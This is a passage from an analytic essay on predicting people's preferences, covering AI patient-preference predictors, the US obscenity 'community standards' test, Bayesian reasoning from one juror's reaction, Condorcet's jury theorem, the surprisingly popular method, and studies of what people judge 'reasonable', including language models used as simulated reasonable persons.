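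Nobody has yet shown that such a system works for real incapacitated patients. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, could predict how 50 synthetic patients would choose between cancer treatments. The researchers had generated these patients' answers from those of real patients. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample choices to 64 per cent with ten, and further examples made little difference.

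A model can also have high average accuracy without detecting differences between people. Gonzalez, Engelhard and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that it is still unclear whether language models can predict individual choices when patients' preferences vary. A useful test would include only patients who disagree with the majority, because a model that had learned only the most common answer would fail it.

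NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype developed in Singapore. The figure comes from the developers, so it needs independent confirmation.

### Does it matter why Irene would refuse?

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to develop the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the reasons behind her preferences. A relative who has shared her life may understand those reasons, but a language model predicts text. Starke and Jox also worried that a personalised model would default to the most common opinions in its original training data, and so could present the community's answer as Irene's own.

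Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, reply to these and many other critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They argue that it helps to know whether someone would want treatment even if nobody knows why, and that relatives' low accuracy suggests they often don't understand the patient's reasons either. A model could also point to evidence for people to check, such as an old email in which the patient, writing to someone whose father could not communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. They regard a model's tendency to fall back on common opinions as a technical problem that better training might solve.

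The first reply is convincing if the aim is to find out what Irene would have chosen. Pettigrew argued that other people's reports can be evidence about one's own values when he defended using statistics about parents to decide whether to become one. A forecast that Irene would refuse can likewise be evidence about her utility function without replacing it. But if respecting her also means deciding for reasons she would have recognised, an accurate forecast isn't enough, and neither is a relative's correct guess if he made it by projecting his own wishes onto her.

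*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises the more practical objection that a model can imitate Irene's writing without predicting her medical choices accurately. Its predictions should be good if her messages contain relevant evidence, such as comments about treatment, risk or religion, but a relative might then learn as much by finding and reading those comments. If her messages contain nothing relevant, it is unclear what the model could add to a prediction from population data.

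### Who should decide?

Patients may care who makes a decision as well as what the decision is. Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 people in retirement homes to imagine being a patient or a surrogate and rank six ways of making the decision. Both groups put a surrogate chosen by the patient first, followed by a family discussion and then a family vote. A statistical rule based on similar patients came last.

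In this study, people in the patient and family roles gave very similar rankings, even though relatives carry the burden of deciding. The participants were not representative, and most were imagining the situation, so real patients and families could still disagree. But the results fit the American studies in which most patients preferred to leave decisions about resuscitation to their family and physician.

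These preferences complicate the case for using the more accurate method. Irene might prefer that Mark decide, even if he has a one in three chance of error and a computer has a one in four chance. If so, her utility function covers how the decision is made as well as its outcome, and letting the computer decide could be wrong by her own standards.

Most proponents don't want a predictor to replace families, though. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that a predictor could inform the surrogate, replace the surrogate, or be an option people can choose in their advance directives. The survey asked about a rule that makes the decision, so the rule's low ranking is little evidence about using a prediction as advice. Frey and colleagues themselves think relatives would benefit from knowing what most patients want, partly because it could alert them to their bias towards treatment.

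Advice could ease families' stress or add to it. Rid and Wendler report that at least a third of surrogates suffer stress from making such decisions, and that confidence about the patient's wishes eases it. But a 70 per cent chance that Irene would refuse also means a 30 per cent chance that she wouldn't. If Mark already felt certain, learning this might make him more anxious.

How accurate a predictor must be depends on its role. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor should clearly outperform relatives if doctors want to use it to challenge them or settle their disputes. Earp and colleagues agree that greater accuracy would make the strongest case, but they think a predictor that is only as accurate as relatives could still help patients who have none and give families an answer faster.

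### The limits of prediction

Another objection is that a prediction of a patient's wishes can't be more reliable than the wishes themselves. In studies of advance directives, many people give different answers when asked again, so a prediction that matches an earlier answer may not match a later one.

A predictor could match a person's answers better than those answers match each other. Suppose Irene has a settled wish to refuse the operation, but each time someone asks, she has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding the question and giving the wrong answer. If two people ask her separately, her answers will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. A predictor that always gave her settled wish would match 90 per cent of her answers.

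This advantage depends on Irene having a settled wish. If her answers differ because she changed her mind, a model trained on old messages may describe values she no longer holds. And if she forms a preference only when asked, as psychologists suspect people do with unfamiliar gambles, there may be no earlier preference to find.

The same limit affects how we should read accuracy figures. Earp and colleagues cite research by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which language models given interviews with people predicted those people's attitudes with about 85 per cent accuracy. This means the models matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the models would have matched 68 per cent (0.85 × 80).

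Earp and colleagues reply that unreliable wishes are a problem for every method. Relatives rely on old memories, and an advance directive may be years out of date, so someone who rejects predictors for this reason should reject directives too. They accept that nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because even if she recovers, she may not want what she wanted before. They recommend comparing methods on hypothetical scenarios, as the studies of surrogates did, and studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they regain it.

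People could also check a predictor while they can still correct it. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion from the critics Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that the predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to approve or edit. Sim, Quek and colleagues tried something similar in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), asking 15 people to train an AI agent to speak for them in future medical decisions. They studied how participants coped with the task and which features they asked for, then sorted the results by how much the agent would do on its own and how much control people would keep.

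## A juror asked to speak for the community

Each juror in an American obscenity trial has to work out what an average member of the community would think, much as Mark had to work out what his mother would want. But the juror has met very few of the community's members. Her answer can help send someone to prison, so it matters how much one person's view reveals about everyone else's.

### The average person in the jury room

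The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, but it doesn't protect obscene material. The test for obscenity comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), the case of a man who had mailed out unsolicited advertisements for pornographic books. Five of his brochures reached a restaurant, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. A work is obscene only if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

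- Would the average person, applying contemporary community standards, find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one?
- Does the work depict sexual conduct, of a kind that state law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way?
- Does the work as a whole lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value?

The justices treated prurience and offensiveness as essentially questions of fact whose answers can differ from place to place. They thought the country too big and diverse for a single standard, and saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people tolerate in Las Vegas or New York. Jurors have to imagine an average person so that they don't judge a work by its effect on someone who is unusually sensitive or impossible to offend.

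A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamling v. United States* dealt with how a juror finds out what the standard is. She may draw on her own knowledge of the average person's views in the area she comes from, and the prosecution doesn't have to call experts. But she must not simply apply her personal opinion. At the trial, the defence had offered a student's survey that asked people around San Diego whether adults should be able to buy the material. The trial judge excluded it because it did not concern national standards. The Supreme Court accepted that this may have been an error but upheld the convictions, so the jurors' impressions of their community counted even though they had not heard the survey evidence.

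In *Smith v. United States* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state legislature cannot declare what community standards are, just as it cannot define "reasonableness". That leaves the juror to speak for the community, and it is unclear how she could consult her knowledge of other people without consulting her own reaction. In *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the Court acknowledged that a judge can achieve only so much by telling jurors to set their private views aside.

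### What one answer reveals

A juror's own reaction is evidence about her community, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose Ruth finds a magazine offensive. Let s be the share of her community who would agree with her. Before considering her own reaction, she thinks every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

If Ruth is a random member of the community, the probability that she finds the magazine offensive is s. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, her reaction makes each value of s more likely in proportion to s. A share of 80 per cent, for example, is now twice as likely as one of 40 per cent. On a graph, her probability density was a flat line at a height of 1. It is now the line 2s, which rises from 0 to 2 and has a triangle of area 1 beneath it. This gives two results:

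- The expected share is the average of s under the new density, which is the integral of s × 2s from 0 to 1, or 2/3.
- The part of the triangle where s is below a half has a base of 1/2 and a height of 1, so its area is 1/4. The chance that most people agree with Ruth is therefore 3/4.

The 3/4 can be derived more quickly. The probability that a random person belongs to the majority is the majority's share of the population. If every value of s is equally likely, that share is equally likely to be anything from 1/2 to 1, so its average is 3/4.

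If Ruth already has some idea of how divided people are, a symmetric Beta distribution, Beta(a, a), can represent it. Its density at a share s is proportional to s^(a−1) × (1 − s)^(a−1), and it works as if she had already heard from 2a people, half saying yes and half saying no. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both. Her own yes adds 1 to the first parameter, so the expected share becomes (a + 1)/(2a + 1).

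| a | What Ruth expects beforehand | Expected share after one yes | Chance that yes is the majority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Near-unanimity, one way or the other | 0.92 | 94% |
| 1 | Any share is equally likely | 0.67 | 75% |
| 10 | A fairly even split | 0.52 | 59% |

A proxy is therefore most informative when people mostly agree and the only doubt is what they agree on. For example, one resident can tell a visitor which side of the road people drive on, but a resident's opinion of a magazine reveals little about the town's view if the town is closely divided. Such a town also seems more likely than most to have a trial about the magazine.

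All of this assumes the juror is a random draw from the community, but lawyers can remove potential jurors and some people avoid serving. Suppose people who would find the magazine offensive were three times as likely as others to end up on the jury. If every share was equally likely beforehand, a yes from a juror chosen this way would raise the expected share to only 61 per cent instead of 67. A no would lower it to 27 per cent instead of 33, because it would be more surprising. If only people who found the magazine offensive could serve, a yes would give no information about the share. Ruth also shouldn't treat her own reaction as a random draw if she knows she has always been the strictest person on her street.

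### False consensus

People use their own choices to predict what others would choose. In 1977 the psychologists Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to read stories about someone facing a choice, then say what they would do and how many of their peers would do the same. Students who favoured an option thought it was more common than did those who rejected it. In another experiment, the researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed expected 62 per cent of other students to agree, while those who refused expected only 33 per cent to. Ross and his colleagues called this the false consensus effect and regarded it as a bias.

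The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that such a difference doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake. If the students started out thinking every share was equally likely, those who agreed should have expected 67 per cent to agree, and those who refused should have expected 33 per cent, which is close to what they said. The two groups can't both be near the truth, but each could be reasoning well from a sample of one. Sen's idea of positional objectivity fits this case, since anyone with the same single observation should make the same estimate. The relatives who predicted a patient's wishes from their own could defend their predictions in a similar way.

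Dawes's argument doesn't justify everything people do. In 1994 Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement asked participants whether they agreed with statements from a personality questionnaire and how many other people would agree. They then examined each person's errors, which should not depend on whether she agrees with a statement if she gives her own answer the right weight. But participants tended to overestimate support for statements they agreed with and underestimate it for those they rejected. Teaching people about the bias or showing them the correct figures did not eliminate it. Participants also relied more on their own answer than on a stranger's, although the two should count equally because each is one person's answer.

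These results make the instruction in *Hamling* look too strict, because Ruth would lose evidence about the average person if she ignored her own reaction completely. The instruction also looks too optimistic, because she will probably give her reaction too much weight even if she tries to use it only as evidence.

### Twelve jurors instead of one

One might expect a whole jury to do better than Ruth alone. The usual argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The Condorcet jury theorem makes four assumptions:

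- There are two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Each voter has the same chance of being right, and it is above 50 per cent.
- The votes are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely.
- People vote for the answer they think is correct.

Under these assumptions, a majority vote among three or more people is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows. If each voter's chance of being right is below 50 per cent, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

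| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem can apply to community standards, because there is a fact about whether most people in a town would find a magazine offensive. Suppose 60 per cent would. If the jurors are random residents and each votes on her own reaction, each has a 60 per cent chance of matching the majority view, and a majority of 11 jurors matches it 75 per cent of the time. Jurors who disobeyed the judge by voting this way would act as a small opinion poll, so it would do no harm if they were overconfident that others shared their reactions.

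Real juries don't fit this model. Federal criminal juries have to be unanimous, and in this town the chance that 12 random jurors would all begin by finding the magazine offensive is about 0.2 per cent. Most convictions would therefore require some jurors to persuade others, after which the votes are no longer independent. Justice John Paul Stevens, in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), cited studies in which a large majority distorted the perceptions of the rest of the group even on neutral subjects, and he expected the effect to be worse for obscenity. He also objected that nobody records which standards the jurors applied, so an appeal court can't check them.

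### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Majorities also fail when most people share a misconception. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. According to RetailWire, McCoy said that only a third of a group of MIT students got it right. A larger group of similar students would be even more likely to vote for the wrong answer. Giving more weight to confident people doesn't help, because those who answered yes were about as confident as those who answered no.

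Prelec and colleagues ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who think it is expect almost everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore too high, and "no" is more popular than predicted.

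An example shows why this should work. Suppose 60 per cent of people would say yes in a world where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90 per cent would in a world where it is. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60 and 90 per cent will say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only 60 per cent do. This is below the average prediction, which makes no the surprisingly popular answer. With ideally rational respondents and a large enough sample, the method always selects the answer that the available evidence best supports.

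In tests with 490 questions, the surprisingly popular method made 21 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48 per cent fewer errors, and made 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge. Art professionals judged whether modern works would sell for more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30 per cent chance of answering correctly, but the majority was right only about 10 per cent of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular method largely removed this bias.

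The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, uses the same two questions to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. It scores each person's prediction for accuracy. It also scores their answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric average of its predicted shares, so surprisingly popular answers earn more. This rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion have reason to think it more common than others expect. The scoring therefore relies on the projection that Ross and his colleagues considered a bias. Suppose everyone begins by thinking all shares equally likely and then updates as Ruth did. If the others answer honestly, someone who finds the magazine offensive can expect about 0.14 for saying so and about −0.63 for denying it.

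It is less clear that surprising popularity can settle questions of value. Suppose 40 per cent of a town call the magazine offensive, when people had predicted 30 per cent. If this were a question about capitals, the result would suggest that the minority knew something. Here it shows that offence is more common than people thought, but not that the other 60 per cent are wrong. The method distinguishes worlds with different correct answers, and it is hard to say what would make the magazine truly offensive in one world and not in another if everyone reacted to it the same way in both. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method to judge artistic merit, but their participants were guessing prices, which the researchers could look up.

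Condorcet's theorem has the same limit because it assumes there is a correct answer. Someone who believes in a single correct utility function could still apply both methods to questions of value, but she would have to show that this function influences people's judgments. Otherwise, more votes only give a more precise count of what people prefer.

### Who decides whether a book has value?

The third question in the *Miller* test is whether the work has serious value. In *Pope*, police detectives had bought magazines from attendants at two adult bookshops in Rockford, Illinois, and the trial judges told both juries to consider how ordinary adults in the whole state would view them. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was correct for prurience and offensiveness but wrong for value, because a work's value doesn't depend on how many people in a community accept it. The Court said jurors should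 ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the work, which can be true even if only a minority of the population would find it.

The justices were looking for something like an attitude-independent standard, and two of them doubted that they had found one. Justice Antonin Scalia accepted the reasonable person as the best reading of the earlier case, but he thought no one could assess literary or artistic value objectively, since accomplished people have found art in a copy of a soup can. He suggested that the reasonable man would have to become a "man of tolerably good taste", a description that gives jurors no usable standard.

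Stevens objected that reasonable people often disagree about such works, and the ruling has no instruction for jurors when that happens. A juror might decide that the many people who see nothing in *Ulysses* are more reasonable than the few who admire it, which would make the majority's taste the standard again. Stevens would protect any work in which some reasonable people could find serious value. Scalia replied that taste is so unpredictable that some reasonable person could find it in any work. Justice Harry Blackmun thought the ruling already protected a work if a minority of reasonable people valued it.

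Stevens's proposal resembles the modest view of objective value that Pettigrew left open, in which one option is better than another only if every permitted utility function ranks it higher. Under the proposal, a work would lose protection only if no reasonable person's utility function assigned it serious value. But jurors would still have to decide who counts as reasonable.

### What people mean by "reasonable"

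Legal theorists disagree about whether a reasonable person does what most people do or what people ought to do. The question matters beyond obscenity cases because juries also use the reasonable person standard to decide whether someone was negligent. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested whether ordinary people combine what is common with what is right when they judge what is reasonable.

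In the first experiment, 48 people said what amount would be reasonable for each of 20 things, such as calories eaten in a day or books read in a year. Tobia compared their mean answers with averages and ideals that other participants had given in an earlier study. For 17 of the 20 items, the reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal. If all three positions had been equally likely, about seven items would have fallen in between.

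In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were on a jury, and 18 of the 20 items were in between. A third experiment with 217 people used 13 amounts that matter in law:

| Amount | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of delay before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Weeks in which a customer can return a product | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what is common and what is good. A formula using both the average and the ideal predicted the answers better than one using either alone.

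These are group averages, so they don't show that any individual combines the two ideas. If 70 per cent of participants had answered the question about trials with the ideal of 7 weeks and the rest with the average of 17, the mean would have been exactly 10. This matters in practice because jurors who all blended the two would roughly agree, while jurors split between them would argue about what the word means.

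Other studies support parts of this account. In four experiments by Jaeger (2021), people's judgments of whether behaviour was reasonable consistently depended on what others do, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost, the test many economists favour. Tobia (2026) reviews more recent studies in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and still favours an intermediate standard.

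There is also evidence against the hybrid view. Baumgartner and Kneer analysed how people use the word "reasonable" and classified only about 17 per cent of uses as descriptive, while most of the others expressed an evaluation. The words judges use to explain it to jurors, such as "ordinary" and "careful", were more descriptive, so the explanation may change the question jurors answer. Three studies in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* also suggest that people's judgments of whether someone acted reasonably depend partly on how things turned out, which the person could not have known when acting.

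If Tobia is right, the ruling in *Pope* may separate literary value from local opinion less than the justices intended. A juror who asks what a reasonable person would admire may be thinking partly of what most people around her admire. But the evidence is indirect, because Tobia's participants judged quantities, not books.

### Language models as reasonable people

Researchers have begun to ask language models what is reasonable. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), the law professor Yonathan Arbel adapted three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts, and collected nearly 10,000 decisions from models. He randomly varied the details of the cases, as in experiments with people, and checked whether the models' answers changed in the same direction as people's had. On negligence, the models gave more weight to what others do than to costs and benefits, as Jaeger's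 participants did. Like people, they also tended to treat hidden fees in a contract as enforceable even when they considered them unfair.

This suggests that judges could use models to learn when their own sense of what is reasonable differs from that of ordinary people. But the original experiments were public, so the models may have learned the results from their training data. A better test would put new cases to the models first, then to people, and compare their answers.

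Matching the average is also easier than matching individuals. In a 2025 study, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built a simulation of each member of an American survey panel from that person's extensive earlier answers. Across 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's averaged only about 0.2, and the simulations' answers varied less than people's.

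The lack of variation matters when simulated answers are used to estimate a community's standards. If we start by treating every possible share of residents who would say yes as equally likely, 12 yeses from 12 random residents would raise the expected share to 13/14, or about 93 per cent. If a model has learned one typical answer and repeats it 12 times, the repetitions add almost no information to the first answer. Even that first answer is not a random draw from Ruth's town, because the model learned from text its developers collected, and many of her neighbours may have written none of it.
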